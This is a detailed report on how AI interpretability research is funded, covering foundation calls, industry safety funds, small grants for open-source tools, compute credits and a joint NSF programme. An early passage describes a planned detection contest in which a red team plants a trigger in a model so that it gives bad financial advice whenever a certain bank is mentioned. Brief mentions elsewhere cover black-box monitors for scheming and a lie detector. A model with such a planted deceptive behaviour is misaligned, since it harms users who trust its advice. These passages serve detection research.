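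Negative results could also qualify for funding. Schmidt Sciences was interested in evidence that black-box fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability, even though such a result would mean the foundation's main hope was mistaken, at least for steering.

The foundation also planned a contest to test detection. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes red teams competing against blue teams, which try to reveal deceptive behaviours they don't know about in advance. For example, a red team might train one model to give bad financial advice whenever a user mentions a certain bank, and leave another unchanged. The blue team would have to find out which model has the problem and what triggers it.

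This is harder than scoring well on a public set of lies, because the blue team can't tune its tools to known answers. But the red team has to plant the deception, and a habit added through a short round of extra training may leave clearer traces than one that developed over the whole of a model's training. The call for proposals does not mention the contest, so the contest may be a separate stage or an earlier plan.

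### Topics, machines and overheads

The pilot excluded much of what university interpretability groups do. Schmidt Sciences said, for example, that research on SAE training objectives would not qualify unless it measured the effect on monitoring or steering. General auditing tools, scientific applications and attempts to forecast how a model will generalize were also out of scope unless they explicitly addressed deception.

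Feucht's research on how models copy whole concepts would not have qualified without such a link. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was broader and allowed work on toy models and new theories of features. Schmidt Sciences ran a parallel call on trustworthy AI that covered some related topics, with awards of up to $5 million and applications due on 17 May.

Successful applicants could choose between money for computing and access to the foundation's own machines, which have GPUs, large-scale storage and fast networks. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, a machine-written summary on effectivealtruism.org, also lists API credits and help from software engineers. If that is accurate, the pilot offered several things that ordinary project grants handle badly.

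The call also limited indirect costs, which are a university's charges for buildings, electricity and administration, to 10%. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) lists this limit among the main terms for its researchers. On a $1 million award, 10% of direct costs is about $91,000, which leaves $909,000 for the project. At a rate of 50%, which is not unusual for US federal grants, the university could take up to $333,000. The limit gives researchers more to spend, but the university must cover the rest of its overhead from other sources, which is easier for a rich university than for a poor one.

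Schmidt Sciences promised decisions for summer 2026. By early October it had announced 28 new fellows in its separate AI2050 programme, but no awards from the interpretability pilot had been publicly announced. Some grants may already have been made, since universities sometimes announce them months later, as Oxford did.

### The AI Safety Fund

The closest industry counterpart is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from these companies and several philanthropic donors. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists Eric Schmidt among the first donors. He also helped fund OpenAI's programme and his own foundation's.

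There is no sign that the AI Safety Fund has paid for mechanistic interpretability. In its first round, it invited selected researchers to study how to evaluate models' abilities and risks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In the second round, it gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, four of them universities. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on biological risks, cybersecurity and AI agents, and none of the project titles refers to a model's internals. The project most relevant to detecting dishonest models, by the nonprofit Apollo Research, uses black-box monitors to look for scheming.

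This is partly because the fund's rules limit support to research on deployed versions of frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum defines these as models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Most of them are closed, so university groups can't do white-box research on them. A very strong open-weight model might meet the definition, but Llama-3.1-8B, which many academic experiments rely on, would not.

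AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity research, limited projects to one year and $600,000. That could be enough to study how well people attack computer systems with and without AI help. Developing a probe, collecting examples of deception and testing the probe on several models would more easily fill the three years that Schmidt Sciences allowed.

The AI Safety Fund accepted roughly one in ten of the more than 100 proposals for its second group of grants, a much higher rate than Oxford reported for OpenAI's grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks. Interpretability could qualify, but the fund has not made it a priority.

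### The objection to company money

A company that funds safety research may favour projects that make its products look safe, and a grantee who hopes for another grant or a job at the company has a reason to soften criticism. The company can also influence the field by choosing which questions to fund. OpenAI presented the alignment of superhuman AI as a difficult but solvable technical problem, so a researcher who wanted to argue that companies should not build such systems would probably have had a poor chance of getting a grant.

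The AI Safety Fund separated its donors from its grant decisions. It told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not disqualify an applicant. It had a conflict-of-interest policy and published a template of the grant agreement, so researchers could check the terms before applying. It also favoured open publication, except for results that could cause harm.

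These protections are useful, but one has weakened. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are the companies that donated, has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum may still award grants fairly, but applicants now have to trust it to keep its founding companies' interests out of the process.

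A different reply is that safety research needs more money than universities can otherwise find, and companies that profit from AI should pay some of it. Schmidt Sciences agrees that there is a shortage but argues that philanthropists should support academics, because companies have weak incentives to fund basic safety science when its benefits arrive slowly and are widely shared.

Foundation-funded research can still have ties to industry. OpenAI provided API access for Schmidt Sciences' 2025 projects, and one grantee, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board. Another grantee, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI. Their selection suggests that neither a link to OpenAI nor public criticism of the industry disqualified someone, though it doesn't show how the foundation treated other researchers.

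The worry that a company will suppress results from research it funds is probably less serious for interpretability than for product testing. OpenAI's leading models were closed when it made its Superalignment grants, so grantees who studied a large model's internals generally had to use another developer's model, such as Llama, and a damaging discovery about that model would not have embarrassed OpenAI. Funders' influence over research topics is harder to dismiss, but it isn't limited to companies. Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call restricted researchers' topics far more than OpenAI's had.

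## Neuronpedia and the software libraries paid for by small grants

University groups that study SAEs rely on software mostly built outside universities. Neel Nanda, who now leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, created TransformerLens, a Python library for reading and changing the activations of language models, mostly small ones. Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, released SAELens, a library for training SAEs and loading ones trained by others. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia, a website with a searchable page for each feature of many SAEs. Visitors can test a feature on their own text, and an API gives programs access to the same data and tools.

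Small grants paid for much of this work and got the tools started cheaply, but researchers who depend on a tool need someone to maintain it for years.

### One feature, from training to a web page

In a report to his donors on Manifund, Bloom gave words that start with the letter M as an example of a concept an SAE can find. Getting such a feature out of GPT-2 small and onto a public page takes five steps:

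1. TransformerLens passes text through the model and collects the activations at one layer, 768 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, 100 million tokens produce about 154 gigabytes, though the training code can discard each batch after using it.
2. SAELens trains the autoencoder. Bloom estimated 12 hours on a machine that costs $3 an hour, or $36. The finished SAE takes up roughly 150 megabytes.
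3. The software passes more text through both networks and saves the passages in which the feature is most active, perhaps ones containing "Monday" or "Michigan". This takes more GPU time, but the saved passages are small.
4. Another language model reads the passages and writes a short explanation, such as "words starting with M". Each feature requires at least one query to that model.
5. Neuronpedia adds the passages and the explanation to its database and publishes the page. A server also has to keep GPT-2 small in memory, so that visitors can type a sentence and see whether the feature responds. Lin could run this model on ordinary processors, but larger ones need GPUs.

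The automatic explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Neuronpedia scored them with an OpenAI method, in which a model predicts a feature's activations from its explanation and software compares the predictions with the real activations. In a post announcing Neuronpedia's public release, Lin described a feature that responds to "cat" only after a colour, as in "blue cat". The explanation "the word 'cat'" often scored higher than the correct one.

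Training SAEs costs little compared with hosting them. Twelve SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 small, would cost about $430 to train at Bloom's prices. Neuronpedia got about 295,000 pages from his SAEs for that model, according to Manifund's *Johnny Lin*. Lin budgeted $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, enough to train 80 to 140 such SAEs. Bloom called his training figure a lower bound, because researchers repeat the training with different settings and on larger models. He thought his computing budget of $10,000 a year might be two to five times too small.

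By March 2025, Neuronpedia had more than four terabytes of data on over 60 million features and other learned concepts from 11 models (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Storing it would cost around $80 a month, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. The larger expenses are the servers that handle visitors' requests and the people who maintain them.

### The grants in order

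In July 2023, Austin Chen of Manifund gave $2,500 from his regranting budget to Neuronpedia, then a game in which players wrote explanations for neurons in GPT-2 small. Chen praised the website and its creator Johnny Lin's record of finishing apps, but had little idea whether the game would help technical AI safety. Anton Makiievskyi, commenting on the funding page, asked why a neural network couldn't write the explanations itself.

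Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, and turned the site into a tool for SAE researchers.

Bloom also changed direction after receiving $25,000 through Manifund that July. He had planned to study small models trained to act in simple grid worlds. Progress was slow, so he asked his two main funders whether he could switch to SAEs in language models. They agreed, and he wrote the training library that became SAELens.

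The table combines Manifund's grant records with what the recipients have disclosed. AISTOF is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lin and Bloom later worked together as Decode Research, which maintains Neuronpedia and SAELens.

| Date | Funder | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
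| July 2023 | Manifund | Neuronpedia | $2,500 |
| July 2023 | Manifund | Joseph Bloom's research | $25,000 |
| 2023 | A funder named only as "EV" | Neuronpedia | $25,000 |
| By early 2024 | Lightspeed Grants | Six more months of Bloom's research | Not given |
| 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | Neuronpedia | Not given |
| By March 2025 | OpenAI's Superalignment programme, AISTOF, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Neuronpedia | Not given |
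| 2024 or later | Neel Nanda expected to pay at least part | Pages for Gemma Scope features | Agreed privately |
| July–August 2025 | Three Manifund regrantors | TransformerLens | About $18,000 |
| August 2025 | Manifund | SAELens and other Decode projects | $6,800 |

The missing amounts probably include the largest ones. OpenAI's published minimum for its Superalignment grants was $100,000, so if Neuronpedia's award followed those terms, it was at least 40 times Manifund's first payment. Some amounts may be missing because the recipients did not want them published. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, said that 52 grantees had asked for no public report. There is no evidence that Lin made such a request.

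Open Philanthropy's role in funding these tools is also unclear. It recommended $70,000 for Nanda's independent interpretability research, but the grant description doesn't mention TransformerLens. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Anthropic appears in Neuronpedia's March 2025 acknowledgements or in Manifund's later list of Neuronpedia's donors. Manifund reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Neuronpedia's infrastructure, but that doesn't show that either company paid for it.

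Decode sought the Gemma Scope grant to help make feature pages for SAEs that Google DeepMind had released. It planned 40 million pages, each with an automatic explanation. In its application on Manifund, Decode said it had generated about 20% of them and would spend the whole grant on computing. Each tenth of a cent per page would add $32,000 to the cost of the remaining 32 million. Nanda suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it, but Manifund's *Neel Nanda*, which lists his donations, shows no payment under the application's title.

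Chen supported the project but found the application short on detail. Lin explained that he had worried about revealing something Google DeepMind wanted to keep private, and then added more information.

### Maintenance on short grants

Lin announced the public release of his game shortly before a three-month grant ran out. He was already paying for servers and other bills with his own money. By 9 February 2024 he had spent all his grants and was funding the site himself, according to Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, testing, bug fixing and fundraising.

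Lin asked for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year. He budgeted about $90,000 for taxes, $5,000 to $7,000 a month for living costs, and the rest for servers and outside help. He considered this close to the minimum and said $500,000 would let him give many tasks to contractors. Chen's $2,500 is the only donation to Neuronpedia on Lin's Manifund account, so the money that kept the site running came from elsewhere.

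Neuronpedia became open source in March 2025, after its developers had spent two months mainly cleaning up and documenting the code, postponing most major changes. Researchers could then add features themselves instead of waiting for Neuronpedia's few engineers. But someone still has to review outside contributors' code, and Lin expected his team to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term.

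Each time a model with a new design came out, TransformerLens developers had to rewrite it in the library's own code and check that the copy behaved like the original. Bryce Meyer, the maintainer, was working on a component called TransformerBridge that would load the original model instead. In Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding*, he asked for $10,000 to continue for two months, plus $3,000 for his mentee Fabian. A total of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of 2025.

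Nanda provided the first $13,000. Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen added about $5,000 between them, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The total, about $18,000, is roughly what NSF spends on NDIF in three days, on average, under its announced budget. NDIF provides much more than a library, but its four engineers don't have to raise money every two months.

Decode has also lost experienced people. Its Gemma Scope application listed Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Tigges, whom Nanda described as the main team member with a research background, decided to leave. Nanda explained on Manifund that he then asked David Chanin, an SAE researcher, to apply for money to work on SAELens, and paid the full $6,800 Chanin requested. At Meyer's rate of $5,000 a month, that would last about six weeks.

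Nanda doesn't say why Tigges left, so short grants may not have been the reason. But they make it easier for employers with permanent jobs to recruit the people who know the code. Linch, in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, believed Anthropic had hired some of the independent SAE researchers the fund had supported. A funder can reasonably count that as a success, because the researchers continue their work with better resources. Anyone who depended on software they maintained would still have to find a replacement.

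Open-source projects outside interpretability report similar difficulties. *Funding Opportunities 2025* (2025), from the team behind the free data-cleaning program OpenRefine, reports that funders were favouring AI and "breakthroughs" over maintenance. A single grant rarely covered the project's operating costs for a full year. Interpretability tools at least benefit from funders' interest in AI.

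### The argument for funding this way

Small grants can reach people before a larger funder is ready to support them. Manifund's regrantors often have $100,000 or more each, and Manifund expects them to make quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund's *Find funding fast* notes that some AI safety funders take months to decide while others take days. The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days in the period that Bergal and colleagues describe, and even a delay of that length matters to someone who is already paying for servers.

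Manifund also argues that part-time grantmakers notice opportunities that professional ones miss, and that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Nanda's grant to Meyer fits this argument. Nanda had created TransformerLens and had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer was trying to solve, so he did not need a long review. Bloom could also change his subject just by asking two donors.

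Chen paid retroactively, which further reduced his risk because Lin had built a working website before asking for money. Chen estimated that three or four weeks of engineering of that quality would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000, so his $2,500 covered an eighth to a quarter of that cost. Funding work this way is efficient for the donor but favours applicants who can afford to work unpaid.

Manifund believes its public grants give recipients a track record that helps them raise more money. Neuronpedia later found larger funders, though those funders could have judged the website directly. Manifund presents Neuronpedia and Bloom as one of its best results, chosen from about 200 projects. Such examples show that a small grant can precede a success, but not how often this happens or whether the success would have happened anyway.

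Relying on experts also concentrates influence. Nanda suggested the applications for TransformerLens, SAELens and the Gemma Scope pages, and he was a funder or likely funder of all three. He disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that some of his projects would benefit from better tools, though he had no financial interest. The Gemma Scope pages made his employer's SAEs easier to use. All three grants may have been good choices, but the tools would be in a weaker position if Nanda lost interest or ran out of money.

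Manifund's regrantors haven't treated software maintenance as a priority. In the funding cycle that began in spring 2025, they gave away $2 million. TransformerLens and SAELens together received about $25,000 of it, just over 1%, while a feature film about the risks of AI received $100,000.

### How many researchers depend on the tools

Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, commenting on Meyer's application, wrote that more than 500 public GitHub repositories relied on TransformerLens in 2025. His examples are Meta, three AI safety organizations and Decode itself, so the figure does not show how many university groups use the library. It could include students' exercises and abandoned projects, and it leaves out private code. Callum McDougall wrote that TransformerLens had been invaluable in creating ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, so a failure of the library would affect teaching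 as well as research.

The evidence of academic output is clearer for the people who built the SAE tools. ML Anthology's page *Nanda, Neel* lists Lin, Bloom, Tigges and Chanin among the 15 co-authors on the SAEBench paper, which appeared in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Open Philanthropy's call that year recommended SAEBench for testing new SAEs. Neuronpedia has also added concepts from AxBench, a benchmark by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, so users can search them alongside SAE features.

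Neuronpedia's page count is a poor measure of how much the site is used, because software generates the pages and people may never open most of them. Better measures would be the number of published papers that rely on its data and the number of API requests from university accounts.

### The projects in 2026

Meyer has released a test version of TransformerLens 3. When he last reported to donors, it covered about 90% of what people did with the previous version. He said it could hypothetically load almost 5,000 models, compared with 200 before. He kept the release in beta until it could do everything the old version did. He also reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year, but didn't name the funder.

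Neuronpedia remains online, and Lin has closed its old request on Manifund because its figures were out of date. He mentioned current and new donors but did not name them. Decode accepts public donations through Ashgro, a nonprofit that handles money for similar projects. The donation page shows one donor, David Chanin, who had applied for a grant to work on SAELens.

Neither Decode nor Neuronpedia is among the recipients in the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expected to distribute $63.64 million. They may not have applied, or may have had enough money from other donors.

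Neuronpedia's code and data are free to copy, so if Decode ran out of money, a university could run its own version with its own models. The university would have to pay for a machine for live experiments and an engineer who understands the code, the two costs Lin struggled to cover in 2024.

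## Compute credits and free clusters

Cloud credits and cluster time can cover one of Lin's two costs, the machine for live experiments. API credits buy only a closed model's outputs, but those are enough for the black-box baselines that Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences asked for.

### API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits to researchers at universities, other research organizations and nonprofits. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company especially wants to help people with limited financial and institutional resources. Staff review applications four times a year, and the credits expire after twelve months.

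OpenAI has published two different lists of topics for the programme. The list on its grants website includes interpretability, with suggested questions such as "How do these models work, mechanistically?" API credits are a poor way to answer that question. The *Researcher Access Program application* omits interpretability and adds economics, multimodal models and the transfer of skills between tasks, so a project doesn't need a narrow safety purpose to qualify.

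Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credits only for work on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). The usual award is $1,000, with larger amounts in rare cases. Staff evaluate applications on the first Monday of each month and sometimes receive thousands in a week.

Recipients get Anthropic's standard models, without fine-tuning or access to unreleased models, and must follow the ordinary usage policy. That policy could cause trouble for a group that labels every feature in a model, since some features will respond to text about weapons or abuse, and the group has to send that text to the API. Anthropic acts when the share of an organization's requests that break its rules passes a threshold, and it makes no exception for participants in the programme.

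Both companies have larger offers for other kinds of research. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which focuses on biology and the life sciences, provides up to $20,000 in API credits (University of British Columbia, *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications*, 2025), or 20 times the usual safety award.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced free ChatGPT access through 2027 for 100,000 academics, each of whom can invite four collaborators, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). R&D World reports that the older credit programme is continuing alongside it. An interpretability researcher could use ChatGPT to write experiment code, but a chat subscription is badly suited to labelling a million features.

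Neither company lists any resulting papers on the pages describing its $1,000 awards. An award this small usually pays for one step of a larger project, so even a complete list of papers would show little about what the credits made possible.

### Google's credits for work on Gemma

Google has given academics cloud credits with several releases of Gemma, its family of open-weight models. With the first release in early 2024, researchers could apply for a share of up to $500,000, according to Google's *Gemma*. A second programme that summer accepted applications until 9 August, according to Google's *Gemma 2 is now available to researchers and developers*.

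In March 2025, Google offered compute credits worth $10,000 per award for research based on its Gemma 3 models (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025). Applications stayed open for four weeks. Google did not require the research to be about safety and presented the programme as a way to promote academic breakthroughs.

The notice *Awarded Google's Gemma Academic Program* reports $5,000 in credits for training and experiments. The recipient hoped to learn more about the "cognitive abilities of large language models". The project could easily include interpretability, but the notice doesn't describe the methods or name a paper.

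Google also has a general credit programme, open to every academic field, that offers faculty members and postdocs up to $5,000 and doctoral students up to $1,000. The credits expire after 365 days. Researchers eligible through Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) can get up to $100,000 from its *Google Cloud Credit Grants*, a partnership with Google. The 2026 call closed on 16 September, and applicants should hear back by early November.

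### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks from AI, opened a free GPU cluster in February 2023. The cluster has 256 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, eight to a machine, according to *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. One machine can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, and two can hold Llama 3.1 405B. CAIS also employs people to help users.

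The *New Project Approval Form* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) restricts use of its compute cluster to machine learning safety projects that CAIS has approved in advance, and excludes work on general capabilities. Approved projects have no fixed limit on GPU-hours, but a single job can run for only 48 hours without special permission, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. CAIS warns that users may be unable to reserve GPUs before conference deadlines.

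The safety condition has not excluded basic interpretability research. The Center for AI Safety's list of research it has supported includes *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Eric Todd, Millicent Li, David Bau and three colleagues. The paper found that a small number of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carry a compact representation of a task. For example, if a prompt gives several pairs of opposites, researchers can extract the representation of "find the opposite" and insert it into another prompt. The finding explains how models learn from examples and has no immediate safety application.

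CAIS also supported Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, who built a lie detector that works by asking a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and examining the answers. A group with API credits could test such a detector on a closed model.

CAIS spent about $2.8 million on the cluster in 2023, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which reproduces details from the charity's tax filing. The programme served 63 projects that year, at an average cost of about $44,000. If the cluster ran from the start of February, it could have supplied about 2 million GPU-hours by the end of the year, at roughly $1.40 each. This is less than half the $3 assumed in earlier calculations, though the cost per hour used would be higher if machines sat idle.

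Open Philanthropy probably paid for much of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cluster. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022, three months before the cluster opened. It later recommended another $4,025,729, and then a final $1,866,559 to cover about a year of operations. The three grants total $11.05 million, but all were for general support, so CAIS could also spend the money on courses, advocacy and its own research. Nobody has published how much went to the cluster.

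The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* reports that 70% of the laboratories that responded to a user survey said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people with free access have a reason to praise it, and those who gained little may not have answered. The newsletter also reports 32 papers by November 2023, but CAIS supported many kinds of safety research, and few of the papers described in detail concern model internals.

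Most university groups can no longer apply to use the CAIS cluster. By September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, which had offered computing support from CAIS to its first 27 safety projects. Another safety funder probably helped to build the cluster.

### The national pilot

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot is the main public alternative in the United States. NSF leads it with other federal agencies and private partners. Its call for AI research opened in May 2024, according to Iowa State University's *Apply for access to compute resources (GPUs) for AI research*. Researchers who apply by the 15th should get a decision by the end of the month, and successful projects last a year.

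The NAIRR call covers projects related to advancing AI research and has no safety condition. An allocation may include computing time, cloud credits or API credits, according to San Diego State University, so NAIRR can support both white-box and black-box work. Applicants must estimate and justify the resources they request.

The pilot's capacity was less useful for modern language models than its size suggested. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the Summit supercomputer provided about 87.5% of the pilot's computing power. Summit had more than 27,500 GPUs, but they were an older generation, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory shut it down in November 2024. The Delta cluster, which now contains NDIF's GPUs, provided about 4%. CSET noted that Meta alone planned to have bought more than 350,000 of the much faster H100 GPUs by the end of 2024.

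The pilot's clearest link to interpretability is NDIF, which lists it as a supporter. The pilot is now being replaced by a permanent operations centre under an NSF solicitation, according to *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, a guide from Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software.

### What a set of SAEs costs

If a university group wants to train one SAE for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and label all the features, it needs its own GPU time, because NDIF's shared service suits short experiments better than long training runs.

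For the amount of text, it can follow Lieberum and colleagues, who stored activations from 8 billion tokens for a single site in Gemma 2. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (8 × 10⁹ parameters) × (8 × 10⁹ tokens) = 1.28 × 10²⁰ operations.

Each SAE will have 32,768 features. Its two weight matrices each contain 4,096 × 32,768 numbers, or about 268 million weights in total. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

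6 × (2.68 × 10⁸ weights) × (8 × 10⁹ tokens) = 1.29 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion such operations per second. If the group's code achieves 40% of that, one GPU completes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on 8 billion tokens | 285 | $855 |
| Train 32 SAEs | 918 | $2,754 |
| Find the passages that activate each feature most, in 100 million tokens | 6 | $18 |
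| Total | 1,209 | $3,627 |

The 32 SAEs have 1,048,576 features between them. Labelling one might require a 1,500-token prompt, containing passages that activate it, and a 50-token answer. At assumed prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, a cheap model could label them all for about $890. A $1,000 award from OpenAI or Anthropic would just cover this. With a model that costs ten times as much, the same award would pay for labelling about 118,000 features, or fewer than four of the 32 layers. Checking the labels would take more queries.

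A $10,000 Gemma award is worth almost three times the GPU bill, but Google offered it for research based on Gemma 3, so this group would have to change models. Google's general credits are more flexible. A faculty member's $5,000 would cover the GPU bill, while a doctoral student's $1,000 would pay to run the model and train only one SAE. On one of CAIS's eight-GPU machines, the work would take just over six days, and the group would have to split it into at least four jobs because of the 48-hour limit.

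These figures assume that everything works the first time and that the group trains all 32 SAEs during a single run of the model. Saving the activations from every layer instead would take about 2.1 petabytes of storage, which costs $42,000 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Training the SAEs one at a time, rerunning the model up to the relevant layer each time, would add roughly $13,000 in GPU time. Training them all together avoids both costs, but the SAEs and their training data would not fit on one GPU, so someone has to write code that splits the work across several.

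Google DeepMind's work suggests that a more ambitious project would cost much more. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs using over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, which took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. That averages roughly 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per SAE. At that rate, 32 SAEs would need about 11,200 GPU-hours and cost $34,000. Their average is higher partly because some of their SAEs had many more features, up to about a million.

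Typical credits are enough for a careful study of a few layers, and the larger awards can pay for one basic set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Neither is enough for the repeated training runs that researchers need to compare several SAE designs across a whole model.

### Speed, expiry and staff

Credits can reach researchers faster than grants, depending on the programme. Anthropic and NAIRR decide monthly. A researcher who narrowly misses OpenAI's March review has to wait until June, then another four to six weeks for the credits. The whole wait could exceed four months, longer than Open Philanthropy expected to need for a full grant decision under its 2025 call.

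Researchers also usually avoid university overhead, because no money passes through the university's accounts. But donors can also prevent overhead on cash awards. Google, for example, bars universities from charging it on its awards of up to $100,000 for research on computing systems.

The expiry dates are a greater problem for slow projects. A doctoral student might spend the first six months building a dataset and then have only six months left to use the credits. OpenAI doesn't extend or reinstate them, and a researcher who moves to another university can't take them. The researcher can apply again, but that restarts the wait.

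Credits also tie a project to one supplier. If a group labels features with a Claude model that Anthropic later retires, other researchers may be unable to repeat the work. Anthropic provides some retired models in special cases, but charges its standard prices and handles these requests outside the credit programme. Google's Gemma credits affect the choice of subject more directly, because they give researchers a reason to study Gemma models in addition to the free SAEs that Google DeepMind provides for them.

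The most important limitation is that credits don't pay people. Meyer asked for $5,000 a month to maintain TransformerLens, which is more than the whole GPU bill for the basic set of SAEs. CAIS's support staff can help when a job fails on the cluster, but a researcher still has to design the experiment and write its code. Funders can avoid this problem by adding computing to a cash grant, as OpenAI says the Alignment Project does for some recipients.

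## Programmes funded jointly by governments and private funders

Governments and safety funders have also paid for research together. A government agency has expert reviewers and established ways of paying universities, while a foundation or company can add money and its own view of which questions matter. NSF did most of the work of describing the topics and choosing the winners in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it started in 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this work in the Alignment Project, which has many more backers.

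### NSF's programme with Open Philanthropy

NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It expected to make about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, and NSF would pass the money on to researchers. The grant is a quarter of the programme's planned total and almost three times what Open Philanthropy gave Bau's laboratory in its three grants from November 2022 to May 2024.

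A learning-enabled system is any system with machine learning components, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. NSF wanted developers of such systems to be able to support their safety claims with rigorous evidence. Interpretability was one possible way to do this. NSF wrote that safety might in some cases require new methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, to find unexpected behaviour that black-box tests would miss.

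NSF and its partners published this description without naming its drafters. Parts of it resemble Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. NSF warned of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what Open Philanthropy had called competent misgeneralization, and gave the same reason for looking inside models that Olah had given. The resemblance suggests that Open Philanthropy influenced the text but doesn't prove it, because many alignment researchers shared these ideas by 2023.

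NSF programme officers chose the outside reviewers, usually three to ten per proposal, and NSF made the final decisions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read proposals, panel summaries and anonymised reviews. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. NSF also agreed to share grantees' annual and final reports with both partners.

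Open Philanthropy therefore gave up its vote, but by watching the review panel it could still learn which groups work on a problem and what experts think of them. That could help with later grants, though there is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy used the information this way.

### Why interpretability fitted badly

NSF required every applicant to state a safety property for a whole system, list the conditions under which it holds, and explain how to test it. It returned without review any proposal that lacked a required part.

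These requirements suit a project like a warehouse robot. An applicant could promise that the robot will never exceed walking speed within two metres of a person, as long as its cameras work and the floor is dry. Such a promise is much harder to write for a study of how Llama stores the location of the Louvre. That study might eventually help someone build a safer system, but it has no safety property of its own.

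An interpretability group could have applied with a more practical project. Suppose a medical chatbot has a probe that reads its activations and blocks an answer when the model seems to be stating a false dose. The group could promise that fewer than one in 1,000 of the answers that reach patients contains a wrong dose, as long as the questions are in English and concern drugs on a fixed list. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests would be

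0.999ⁿ.

This falls below 5% at about 3,000 tests, so the group would need about 3,000 answers in a row without a wrong dose to support its promise at the usual 95% confidence level. But this tests the chatbot and the probe together. The group could pass without explaining how the model represents doses, which many interpretability researchers would want to study.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries from the joint programme. Open Philanthropy later made adversarial testing a priority in its own 2025 call, so the joint programme evidently differed from what Open Philanthropy would fund alone.

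In the first group of awards, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. NSF's summaries don't describe any of them as a study of model internals. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Two deal with generative AI. Harvard planned to develop mathematical guarantees that such systems would behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to develop algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints.

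A one- or two-sentence summary can leave out a method. The University of Wisconsin's project, for example, aims to detect data unlike a model's training data, which researchers often do using the network's activations. Still, the first $10.9 million paid for little or no research mainly intended to explain a model's computations. It is unclear whether NSF rejected such proposals or received few of them.

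### The money behind the Alignment Project

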